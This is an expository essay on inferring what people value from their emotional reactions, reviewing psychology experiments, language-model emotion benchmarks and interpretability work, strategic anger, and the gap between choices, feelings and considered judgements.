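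The individual probabilities matter too. In the table, a bad mood has a 20 percent chance of producing an outburst. If the chance were 70 percent, the outburst would raise the probability of the mood explanation slightly, from 0.40 to 0.44. The table also gives a user who was in a bad mood the same 20 percent chance of anger a week later, although the mood has probably passed by then. If it has, and her chance of staying calm is 98 percent, the final probabilities change only a little, to 0.21, 0.57 and 0.22.

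A bigger problem is that a user who cares about formatting might agree only to changes she expects to like. She would then probably be calm after a permitted edit. If the chance that she would be calm under the formatting explanation were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the probability of that explanation would stay at 0.34. The assistant would learn more from her reaction to a permitted edit that turned out ugly.

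### How people make this inference

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested whether people infer what someone believes and wants from their emotional reaction. In their story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She may want him to live or to die, and she may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned whether John had survived, saw a photograph of Grace's face when she found out, and rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was. The researchers recruited about 60 people per group on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used answers from 45 to 58 people in each.

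People who saw only the one photograph could tell what Grace wanted but usually not what she had believed. Another group also saw her reaction to the outcome she was expecting, and they worked out both her belief and her desire in all eight versions of the story. If she looked happy beforehand and unhappy afterwards, they concluded that she had been wrong about the flight. Participants could infer little about her beliefs from a look of surprise mixed with pleasure or dismay, even though other participants could see the surprise in the same faces.

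In a second story, Grace finds an unlabelled container of white powder and puts some in John's coffee. She believes either that it is sugar or that it is poison. This time, people could use her action as evidence too. When her expression fitted the obvious explanation of her action, people could infer both her belief and her desire from a single photograph. In one version, though, Grace wanted John to live, believed the powder was poison and was pleasantly surprised when he survived. People recognised that she had wanted him to live, but decided that she must have thought the powder was sugar, which explains her action but not her surprise. Wu and colleagues suggest that observers may make up beliefs and desires in this way when someone acts under coercion or from addiction.

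The study's model adds a term for actions to the reverse-appraisal formula, but goes straight from mental states to faces, leaving out the felt emotion. To estimate the model's terms, the researchers asked separate groups to judge how plausible each combination of belief and desire was at the outset, how likely Grace was to use the powder in each case, and how well each face fitted. The model's answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.95 or higher in each of the main experiments. Without the faces, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.53. A regression that predicted answers directly from features of the faces and events, with no model of Grace's mind, had a median correlation of 0.58 on cases outside its training set.

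People's inferences from reactions to mental states closely match the reactions they expect from those mental states. This shows that their theory of emotion is consistent, but not that it is correct. The people in the photographs weren't reacting to news of a plane crash. The researchers chose the faces by assuming that people look pleased when they get what they want, and they counted a participant's answer as right if it matched the mental state they had started from.

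From an early age, children seem to infer desires more easily than beliefs. According to research that Wu and colleagues cite, toddlers can tell from an adult's reaction that she likes a food they dislike by 18 months, but not at 14 months. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, Wu and Schulz (2017) tested 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed the same from the expected outcome to the real one, the children could tell what she wanted but did not consistently work out what she had believed. This is encouraging for an assistant that mainly needs to know what a user wants, as long as it doesn't rely on her anger to work out what she thinks happened.

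### Smiles and their context

De Melo and colleagues studied how people use each other's emotions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. In one experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against a computer character called Ethan, who defected once and then copied whatever the participant had done in the previous round. With some participants, Ethan smiled when both had cooperated and looked regretful when he had exploited them. With others, he played the same strategy but swapped the two expressions. People cooperated 45 percent of the time with the Ethan who seemed to enjoy cooperating, and 24 percent of the time with the one who seemed to enjoy exploiting them.

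To find out what people inferred from Ethan's facial expressions, the researchers compared them with written statements. They asked 926 people online to imagine a round of the game and rate from 1 to 7 how likely Ethan was to cooperate next. After mutual cooperation, the average was 3.7 if he showed no reaction, 4.9 if he smiled and 4.7 if he wrote "I like this outcome". People also expected more cooperation if he showed regret after exploiting the participant, whether through his face or in writing. A smile after exploitation made no difference, perhaps because people already assumed that he was pleased with himself.

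Another 1,256 people reported what they thought Ethan's expressions meant. They took joy to mean that the outcome suited his goals and sadness to mean that it didn't. They took anger to mean that he also blamed the participant, and regret to mean that he blamed himself. The theory predicts these appraisals. When another 426 people read the appraisals as sentences instead of seeing faces, their expectations followed a similar pattern. In a separate experiment, 145 students played the game for points, and a statistical analysis suggested that they decided whether to cooperate based partly on how they thought Ethan had appraised the last round.

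De Melo and colleagues argue that when a person smiles at something a machine has done, the machine "would do well not simply to view the smile as a reward" and should instead use the context to work out what the smile means. A user might smile because an assistant's mistake was funny, and an assistant that treated the smile as a reward would learn to make more funny mistakes.

### Preferences about other people

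Some emotions make sense only if the person feeling them cares about more than her own gain. Houlihan and colleagues studied such emotions in *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two players compete for a pot of money. Each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they share the pot, and if only one steals, that player takes it all. If both steal, neither gets anything.

Their 2023 study concerns the forward step, from events to emotions. Online observers predicted how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief, and the researchers built a model to reproduce these predictions. The model first infers from a player's choice how much she values money, fairness and her reputation. It then compares the outcome with those values and with what she expected, and converts these appraisals into emotions. When the model assumed that players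 cared only about money, it could not account for the observers' predictions. The observers considered players' social preferences when predicting nearly every emotion, and both they and the model adjusted their predictions when given a little information about the individual player. The angry user may be similar, since an assistant that assumed she cared only about a usable file could not explain her anger at not being asked.

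Inferring social preferences from emotions seems to be harder. *Disentangling Social and Material Preferences from Emotional Expressions* (2026) reports an experiment with 323 people based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something, here several resources, and the other accepts or refuses. Participants saw how pleased or displeased other players were with various divisions. They then inferred which resources those players wanted and their social preferences, meaning how they weighed their own share against the other person's. Participants' accuracy about the resources depended on how clearly the reactions distinguished one preference from another. Their estimates of the social preferences corresponded only weakly to a Bayesian model's and clustered near the middle of the scale.

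People may already have such strong assumptions about how selfish others are that a few reactions don't change them. Or the measure may have been too crude to detect what they had learned. Either way, people who can read one kind of preference from emotions may not be able to read every kind.

*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) also found a weaker match than Wu and colleagues did. It reanalysed data from 711 people who each played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that showed facial expressions. Its model represents social preferences as an angle, θ. A player values an outcome at cos θ times her own payoff plus sin θ times the other player's, so 0 degrees means pure self-interest and 45 degrees equal weight on both payoffs. After each round, the model updates its estimate of θ from the opponent's move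 and facial expression.

The estimates correlated at 0.36 with participants' ratings of their opponent's reputation, and the model's predictions of cooperation correlated at 0.42 with what participants expected. Differences in method probably explain some of the gap between the two studies' results. Wu and colleagues compared their model with ratings averaged over about 50 people and took its probabilities from other participants, while Terada and colleagues compared theirs with individuals and derived its probabilities from theory. Terada and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have ignored or misunderstood the faces.

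In the simulation, an opponent who exploited people while showing cooperative emotions came out as more considerate than her moves alone would suggest. This is a little worrying, because anyone who reasons like the model could be deceived in the same way.

### Agreement is not accuracy

These experiments mostly compare people's judgments with those of a model designed to reproduce them. Houlihan and colleagues say their 2023 study tests whether the model reproduces the observers' theory of emotion, not whether that theory is accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers need real reactions and an independent record of what caused them.

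In *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) showed 93 people 88 silent five-second clips of players on the game show *Golden Balls* learning the result, and asked them to guess which of four outcomes each player was reacting to. They were right 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance, and nobody got more than 53 percent. When both players had tried to steal and lost everything, people were right only 16 percent of the time. They mostly thought these players had just agreed to share the money, and they did worse when they were most confident.

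A Bayesian model reproduced the pattern in people's errors. Houlihan and colleagues think that people compared the emotions they saw in the clip with the emotions they expected in each outcome. That would be sensible if their expectations were right, but someone who has just failed to cheat another person on television may not look the way viewers imagine. Viewers with the same wrong expectation will still agree with each other.

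An assistant has an easier task in one respect, because it usually knows what it has just done. The people watching the clips had to work out the event from the reaction, while reverse appraisal starts with the event. *Deriving meaning from others' emotions* points out that most studies of what people infer from emotional expressions also make the cause clear, such as a test result or an offer in a negotiation. But an assistant can know exactly what it changed and still wrongly assume that the user is reacting to it. She may instead be reacting to an email from her boss that she read after seeing the new font.

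None of the experiments with a known event checked the inferred desire against what a real person wanted. Grace was fictional, and a computer program generated Ethan's feelings. The accuracy of reverse appraisal is therefore largely untested for real people reacting to known events, which is the case that matters here.

### Can language models do it?

Language models are trained on a lot of text in which people explain why they are angry, so they may have learned something like appraisal theory without anyone programming it in. Several recent tests cover parts of the inference from a person's emotional reaction back to what they care about.

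*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) uses short stories that vary systematically in how the character would appraise events. Models have to infer the character's emotion from the story, or the outcome from the emotion. This partly tests whether models reason about the character's state or just respond to emotional words. Wu and colleagues' regression illustrates the difference, since it linked features directly to answers and matched people much less well than a model of Grace's mind did. But inferring an outcome from an emotion is like guessing why a friend is sad, whereas an assistant that has just reformatted a file knows the outcome and needs to infer what the user wanted.

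*CAREBench* (2026) tests the forward direction in more detail. Given a description of a situation, a model has to explain in writing how the person would appraise it, rate the appraisals on scales and predict the person's emotions. The benchmark also tests whether the written reasoning improves the ratings and predictions. These skills matter for reverse appraisal because a model that is wrong about what makes people angry will draw the wrong conclusions from their anger. However, *CAREBench* compares the models' answers with those of human observers judging someone else's situation. A model that matched the observers perfectly would share their mistakes, which could be like the ones viewers made about *Golden Balls*.

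Of the three, *CogToM* (2026) is the closest to reverse appraisal. It tests 36 social abilities, including inferring an earlier event from someone's reaction, explaining reactions that are unusual for the situation and understanding that different people want different things. For this last ability, it cites the experiment in which toddlers used an adult's reaction to work out which of two foods she liked, which is a very simple form of reverse appraisal.

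A more demanding test could use real users. Researchers could collect angry messages from people whose files an assistant had just changed, along with a record of the changes, and ask a language model what each person cared about. They could then check whether its answers predicted which edits those people accepted or undid in their next few documents. A model could fail this test even if its interpretation of the messages matched that of every human judge.

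## Whether an expression shows what a person feels

The reverse-appraisal formula includes the probability that someone who feels an emotion will express it in a certain way. Research on faces, voices and writing suggests that real expressions are less reliable signs of emotion than the angry message in the earlier example, which used invented numbers.

### Symptom, report and appeal

An expression can be a symptom of a feeling, as when someone's voice shakes because she is frightened. It can be a report, such as "I'm furious about the font". It can also be an appeal, an attempt to get other people to do something. Díaz and Blatter's *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions* treats crying as an appeal for help, shouting as a demand that people back off, and smiling as an invitation to be friendly or to celebrate.

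To interpret a symptom, you have to know how often the feeling causes it and what else could cause it. A voice can also shake from cold, for example. A report's reliability depends on how well the speaker knows her own feelings and how willing she is to share them. An appeal depends on what she wants from you and what has worked before, so it can make her wishes clear while revealing little about her feelings.

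Many messages combine a symptom of emotion with an appeal. The user with the reformatted project plan doesn't report that she is angry when she types "Why do you always wreck everything?", but the exaggeration is probably a symptom of anger, and the question is an appeal to stop and put things back.

Díaz and Blatter also distinguish whether an expression is deliberate from whether it is genuine, meaning that the person feels the emotion it suggests. Someone may frown on purpose so that others notice her real anger, or smile out of habit without being happy. So even if an assistant could tell that a user swore deliberately, it could not conclude that she was calm.

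Knowing whether an emotion is genuine isn't enough to decide how to respond. A child who screams because he can't have candy for dinner is really angry, but his parents still shouldn't give it to him. It is wise to back away from a shouting stranger even if he isn't angry, because someone who shouts may be more likely to attack whether or not he is angry. Similarly, a user who fakes fury at a company's assistant may still be about to cancel her subscription.

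According to *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026), the psychologist Alan Fridlund holds that facial expressions are always strategic messages rather than symptoms of a feeling, so it makes no sense to call them sincere or insincere. Prégent accepts that expressions can be either symptoms or strategic messages, but points out that emotion-recognition software treats them all as data about an inner state. Such software would misread a busy mother who smiles to keep her toddler walking.

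### How much a face reveals

The largest body of evidence concerns faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on the common belief that six emotions each have a characteristic facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. It cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In those studies, the expected face appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. The intensity of the face and the measured intensity of the emotion correlated at 0.31.

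The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report* quotes Barrett as saying that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. Other popular accounts of this research give 30 or 35 percent.

A scowl can be good evidence of anger even if most angry people don't scowl. If 25 percent of angry people scowl and 5 percent of everyone else does, a scowl is five times as likely from an angry person. But people also scowl when they concentrate. If 25 percent of people who aren't angry scowl while working on a spreadsheet, a scowl in that setting isn't evidence of anger. Most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion, which is one of the two rates a learner needs for this comparison.

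Barrett and colleagues also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and supposedly shows real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did, as one would expect if smiles are largely appeals to other people.

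The link between faces and feelings may seem weaker than it is because studies measure feelings poorly. Researchers usually ask people what they felt or assume that a certain event causes a certain emotion, and both methods can be wrong.

A later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), produced similar numbers. It found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 with partial ones included, and a correlation of 0.30 for intensity. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued the opposite from the same results, because the association is larger than 76 percent of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

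A correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of people's expressions and the intensity of the feelings they report is large for a field that mostly studies average tendencies. But it means that the first accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in the second, so the intensity of an expression doesn't help much in judging what one person feels on one occasion.

The psychologist Alan Cowen and his colleagues are more optimistic about faces. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), they collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. They used the faces to predict how each video made viewers feel on average. Predictions from one person's face correlated with the reported feelings at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who had watched a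 video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80.

One viewer's face therefore reveals little about a video, although many viewers' faces together reveal a lot. The study doesn't directly show how well a face reveals the person's own feelings, because the researchers compared each face with other viewers' reports, and people can feel very differently about the same video. The researchers also told participants to be expressive, after people in pilot studies said they had held back. Some of the researchers work at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition software.

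*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) analyzed 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each of 16 expressions tended to occur in particular situations, such as weddings or sports competitions, and these associations were 70 percent the same across 12 regions of the world. This is evidence that expressions are linked to situations, but not that they show feelings, since wedding guests may smile to be polite.

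These results give AI developers more reason to use expressions to evaluate a product than to infer what a particular person feels. If thousands of users write angrier messages after an update, the update probably annoyed people, even if nobody can tell what any one of them felt.

### Voices and written messages

Most users of AI assistants type or speak, so their facial expressions aren't available as evidence. Researchers usually use outside listeners' labels to train software to recognise emotion in speech. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained this way could predict the emotions that speakers reported. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

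In one set of 273 unscripted monologues, a speech model rated how calm or excited the speakers were. Its ratings had an agreement score of 0.48 with outside listeners' ratings, but only 0.03 with the speakers' own. The model had learned what excitement sounds like to other people. Models were better at predicting whether speakers felt good or bad, scoring about 0.3 in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a general-purpose language model, read transcripts and scored 0.34 on good or bad feelings and 0.04 on excitement.

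Agreement was much higher when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b rate the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. The model's agreement with speakers about whether their feelings were good or bad was 0.8 at level 5, 0.49 at level 4, and near zero at the lowest levels. This is encouraging for learning values from emotions, because the reactions that matter most would also be the easiest to read.

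The result needs checking, though. A language model supplied the significance ratings, and people may have more extreme feelings about important things, which would make good and bad feelings easier to tell apart. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and how positive the speakers felt, but feelings about important things could still be more extreme in both directions.

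Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, ran a similar test on writing. They collected 729 social media posts, many with images, from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored these labels with F1, which combines the share of the writer's emotions that a reader finds with the share of the reader's labels that match the writer's. The models scored 0.40. People of the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28.

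The models did better because they found more of the emotions, 50 percent compared with 29 percent for the readers most like the author. Only 38 percent of the models' labels were right, the same as for those readers. The models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. Some of the errors are also harmless, since the list includes similar emotions such as grief and sadness. But each author knew what had happened to them, and readers can't find an emotion that the author left out of the post.

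### People who show more or less than they feel

After an assistant ruins her file, a user might write "Great, another masterpiece." Read literally, this is praise. An assistant that knows what it did to the file can probably recognize the sarcasm, but a simple scan for negative phrases, like the one in Claude Code, would miss it.

An assistant that scans messages for swear words would overreact to people who swear all the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that one user swears in 90 percent of her angry messages and 60 percent of her calm ones. If the assistant starts with a 50 percent probability that she is angry, a swear word raises it to only 60 percent. Another user swears in 30 percent of his angry messages and 1 percent of his calm ones, so the same word from him raises the probability from 50 to 97 percent. An assistant should therefore compare a message with the user's own habits.

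Cowen and colleagues found something similar between countries. People in Japan showed many emotions, including joy and disgust, less intensely than people in North America and Europe. Models trained in the United States or Japan worked poorly in the other country, but they worked much better once the researchers adjusted for how intense expressions usually were in each. Only 61 people took part in Japan.

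Norms for expressing emotion also differ between men and women, and between an office and a private chat. A woman who has learned that anger gets her called difficult may write a measured complaint where a colleague would swear. An assistant that ignores this will underestimate how much she minds.

Adjusting for people's habits won't help much with someone who goes quiet when she is upset. If she normally writes long, friendly messages, a reply of "ok" might be a sign of distress, or she might be getting on a train. Some people also have alexithymia, which makes it hard to put emotions into words, so asking them may not help either. A system that counts the absence of complaints as satisfaction will consistently misjudge such people.

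### How a language model represents emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model tracks emotions in a conversation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave a pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector, whose strength they could measure in any other text.

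The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote that a coworker had been promoted for a project the user had built alone, the "angry" vector became active even though the message didn't mention anger.

The model also distinguished the user's emotion from the tone of its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages that a good assistant would not answer in the same tone, such as a complaint that its last answer was useless. The vectors active at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those active just before the reply. The "loving" vector rose before the reply in every case. In further tests, the model represented the current speaker's emotions separately from the other party's.

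An active emotion vector doesn't necessarily mean that the model thinks the user feels that emotion. In one test, a user said she felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active. The model was representing the danger, even though the user sounded happy. The vectors also tend to track the emotion relevant to the current phrase, not anyone's mood over time.

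The researchers trained a separate detector on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their feelings. It identified the hidden emotion from 15 options with 76 percent accuracy. However, it gave messy results on ordinary documents, so it may have learned quirks of the training dialogues.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the vectors represent concepts of emotions and are not emotional states. An assistant could still use them to read users, since it can recognise anger without being angry. More importantly, they point out that people's brain activity varies a lot between instances of the same emotion, while the model has one consistent pattern for each emotion. And since the model wrote the stories that the vectors came from, the patterns may reflect how angry people behave in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues did not compare the vectors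 with what real users said they felt.

### Anger as a way of getting things

People also show anger because it influences others. Van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead's *An interpersonal approach to emotion in social decision making* (2010) explains how, using their Emotions as Social Information model. People rarely know exactly what others want, and others may have reasons to hide it, so people use each other's emotions as clues. Someone's emotion can influence an observer through the conclusions she draws from it or through her own emotional reaction. The model predicts that the emotional reaction matters more when people cooperate, as when a cheerful colleague cheers up the whole team. When people compete, they trust each other less and treat emotions as strategic information.

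The same three psychologists had tested this in 2004 with people who negotiated by computer. Participants conceded more to an opponent who sent angry messages than to one who sent happy ones, because they took the anger to mean that the opponent couldn't be pushed much further. That inference is sensible, so negotiators have a reason to fake anger. Faking it can backfire, though. In later experiments by Stéphane Côté and colleagues, people trusted an opponent less and demanded more from him when his anger looked fake. An assistant reading typed messages has little chance of noticing that anger is fake.

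A person's anger can also lead others to blame someone else. In one experiment in *Deriving meaning from others' emotions*, 179 people read about a friend who had been in a car accident, in a story that didn't say who caused it. On a seven-point scale, they rated another person's responsibility at 4.7 when the friend was angry, 3.9 when the story mentioned no emotion and 3.4 when the friend was regretful. An assistant that reasoned like these readers might accept blame for changes an angry user had made herself.

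The psychologists Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that anger evolved for bargaining. In their theory, a person gets angry when someone gives too little weight to her interests, and her anger pressures the other person to give them more by threatening harm or an end to cooperation. The anger can serve this purpose and still be completely sincere. The theory fits the user who is angry that nobody asked her about the font. But it also predicts that people with more bargaining power will get angry more easily, and in a 2009 study they found that physically stronger men were more prone to anger and reported more success in conflicts. If the theory is right, a person's anger partly reflects her bargaining power.

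### What happens when an assistant gives in

In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles complaints for a software company and can pass 30 of every 100 to a human engineer. Forty of the complaints are serious and 60 are minor. Half of the users in each group never show anger. At first, the other 20 users with serious problems write angry messages, and so do 6 users with minor ones. Users with serious problems are five times as likely to write angrily as users with minor ones, so the assistant sensibly passes on the angry complaints first and fills the remaining places at random.

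Users notice that anger works, and more of those with minor problems start to show it.

| Angry users with minor problems | How many times as likely anger is with a serious problem | Chance of an engineer, serious and angry | Chance of an engineer, serious and quiet | Serious problems among the 30 passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.0 | 100% | 5% | 21 |
| 18 | 1.7 | 79% | 0% | 16 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% | 12 |

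By the last row, anger no longer indicates how serious a problem is. The assistant would do just as well by drawing lots, which would also send an average of 12 serious problems to an engineer. But a lottery would give quiet users the same chance as everyone else, while here none of their problems reach an engineer. Quiet users were already badly off in the first row, before anyone had exaggerated.

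If the assistant detected the change and stopped favouring anger, users would have less reason to display it, and the remaining anger might become informative again. The assistant would then have reason to favour anger again.

People have a reason to feign anger only when it gets them more than a calm request would. The user with the project plan isn't competing with anyone for her old layout. If the assistant restores it just as readily when she asks politely, she has no reason to feign anger, and her next outburst is more likely to be real.

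### Does strategic anger still reveal what people care about?

Even calculated anger can be some evidence of what a person wants, because people don't bother to put it on for things they don't care about. Suppose showing anger raises a user's chance of getting what she wants by 50 percentage points, but she loses 2 units of value to the effort and embarrassment. Showing anger is worthwhile only if she values the result at more than 4 units, so her calculated anger shows that she does.

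How much an angry message shows about a person's feelings depends on how reluctant that person is to send it. Swearing at a machine offends nobody and takes a second, so many users may do it over minor problems. Shy users are more reluctant, and one might stay polite about a problem that matters eight times as much to her as the one another user swears about. An assistant that compared their messages would wrongly conclude that the user who swore cared more.

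Strategic anger is more useful for comparing one person's complaints than for comparing different people. If a user accepts ten edits and complains angrily about the eleventh, she probably cares more about that one, even if the anger is feigned. Her anger shows how much she wants something at that moment, as a child's screaming for candy does.

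## Choices, feelings and judgements as measures of preference

A child who screams for candy at dinner would choose it if his parents let him. He might feel sick afterwards, and in twenty years he will probably agree that they were right to refuse. His choice, his feelings and his later judgement could each count as a measure of his preferences. Designers who want to learn preferences from anger have to decide which of these the anger is evidence for.

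### What choices show

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices, are supposed to show both what a person prefers and how strongly. Many designers of recommendation systems rely on revealed preferences when they assume that the post a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy gets upset, the second asks which apple he would have picked. The first boy says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

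Sen's answer depends on distinguishing sympathy from commitment. Learning that someone has tortured other people shows your sympathy if it makes you feel sick, and your commitment if you feel no worse off but think it is wrong and are ready to help stop it. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), a blog post about his work, quotes his claim that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

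If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he would have lost nothing when the other boy enjoyed the large one. Sen takes his anger as a sign that he would have chosen out of commitment, presumably to good manners. His anger therefore reveals that he wanted the large apple, which his choice would have hidden. But commitment also makes it harder to infer values from emotions. A person who works to stop torture, even though knowing about it doesn't make her feel worse, has a value that her emotions don't show.

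The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo chooses to die because he believes Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. Anger has the same problem, since a user may be angry only because she wrongly thinks an assistant has deleted a paragraph.

Choices can also change with conditions that seem irrelevant, such as which option is the default. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose keeping only the rankings that hold despite such changes. In their definition, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available.

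Suppose a user can have a document in its old layout, in a new layout or as plain text. She picks the new layout when she is calm and the old one when she is angry, and she never picks plain text if she can have either layout. Both layouts rank above plain text, but neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, such rankings never form a cycle. They also show that any criterion that ranks more pairs of options must sometimes contradict a choice.

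But their rule gives no answer when her angry and calm choices conflict. A designer could refine it by leaving out choices people make in anger, but trusting calm choices more would be another normative assumption.

### How outcomes feel

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished an outcome's decision utility, which is its weight in someone's choice, from its experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels at the time. In their 1993 experiment, 32 men held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 percent chose the longer one.

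Most of the men chose the longer trial, which contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some more. Kahneman proposed that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end. If he was right, an assistant might get a good rating for a frustrating session by ending it on a friendly note.

The economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues studied whether people would choose what they expect to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), they gave people hypothetical decisions, such as whether to take a better-paid job that leaves less time for sleep. People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, with some systematic exceptions. For example, they were more likely to say they would choose the better-paid job than to expect it to make them happier. A sense of purpose,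 control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

A later study by Benjamin's group examined a real decision. It surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after they had ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. The trade-offs implied by the students' expected happiness, for instance about prestige, differed substantially from those implied by their rankings. The trade-offs implied by their expected life satisfaction were closer. This suggests that feelings are a worse guide to choices than overall evaluations are, but the students were predicting their feelings, which people often do badly.

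### When the measures disagree

The third measure, considered judgement, is what a person would rank higher after thinking it over with the relevant facts. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a similar notion, ideal preferences, which people would have if they were rational and informed. The table shows three invented cases in which the measures disagree.

| Case | What she chooses | What her feelings favour | What she would judge best |
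|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps scrolling through a feed and feels worse | Scrolling | Stopping | Stopping |
| She looks after her ill father and resents it | Looking after him | Stopping | Looking after him |
| She is content to earn less than men who do the same job | Accepting it | Accepting it | Objecting, if she knew the reasons for the gap |

In the first case, her bad mood is better evidence of her considered judgement than her scrolling. But people sometimes feel bad about a choice only afterwards. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who lingers on an angry video, enjoys it in the moment and regrets it later. A system that measured the user's feelings during the video would make the same mistake as one that measured viewing time.

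The daughter's resentment is good evidence that looking after her father is hard on her, but it doesn't show that she would prefer to stop. She may resent her brother for not helping, or want one free evening a week. She may even resent the work because she takes it so seriously, since a daughter who cared less could leave. An assistant that took her resentment to mean she wanted to stop would recommend a nursing home to someone who has already decided against it.

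The third case is harder because, as Li notes, crediting Sen, people's preferences can adapt to constrained circumstances. The underpaid woman may be content because she expected little. Even her considered judgement might not help if she has spent her life among people who think the gap is fair. Her lack of anger is then poor evidence that nothing is wrong. If she does feel a flash of anger that she can't justify, it may be mistaken, but it may also be the first sign that she has a complaint. The philosopher Alison Jaggar calls feelings that go against what people are supposed to feel "outlaw emotions", and argues that they can reveal injustice before anyone can explain it.

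An emotion is most directly evidence of how a situation feels to a person and what seems to her to be at stake. It is weaker evidence of how she ranks her options, whether by choice or by judgement, because a ranking compares at least two options. A daughter's resentment shows how she feels about looking after her father, but not how she would feel about leaving him.

### Anger in a Twitter feed

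In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected with how users felt about them and what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The algorithm selected tweets by predicting what a user would do, such as reply, retweet or linger for two minutes, so its selections roughly represent revealed preferences.

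The users read the algorithm's selection of tweets and the recent tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author had expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table compares the two sets in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
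| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, since a company should want its users to come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Overall, they still wanted the selected tweets slightly more than the recent ones, but among political tweets they wanted the selected ones less. More anger in a feed therefore doesn't always mean that people like the feed less.

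The researchers then simulated a feed that put the tweets users wanted first. It contained less anger than the algorithm's selection and made readers less angry, so users seem to count anger somewhat against a tweet. But hostility fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users may object more to being a target of anger than to anger they share, which is another reason to ask what an emotion is about.

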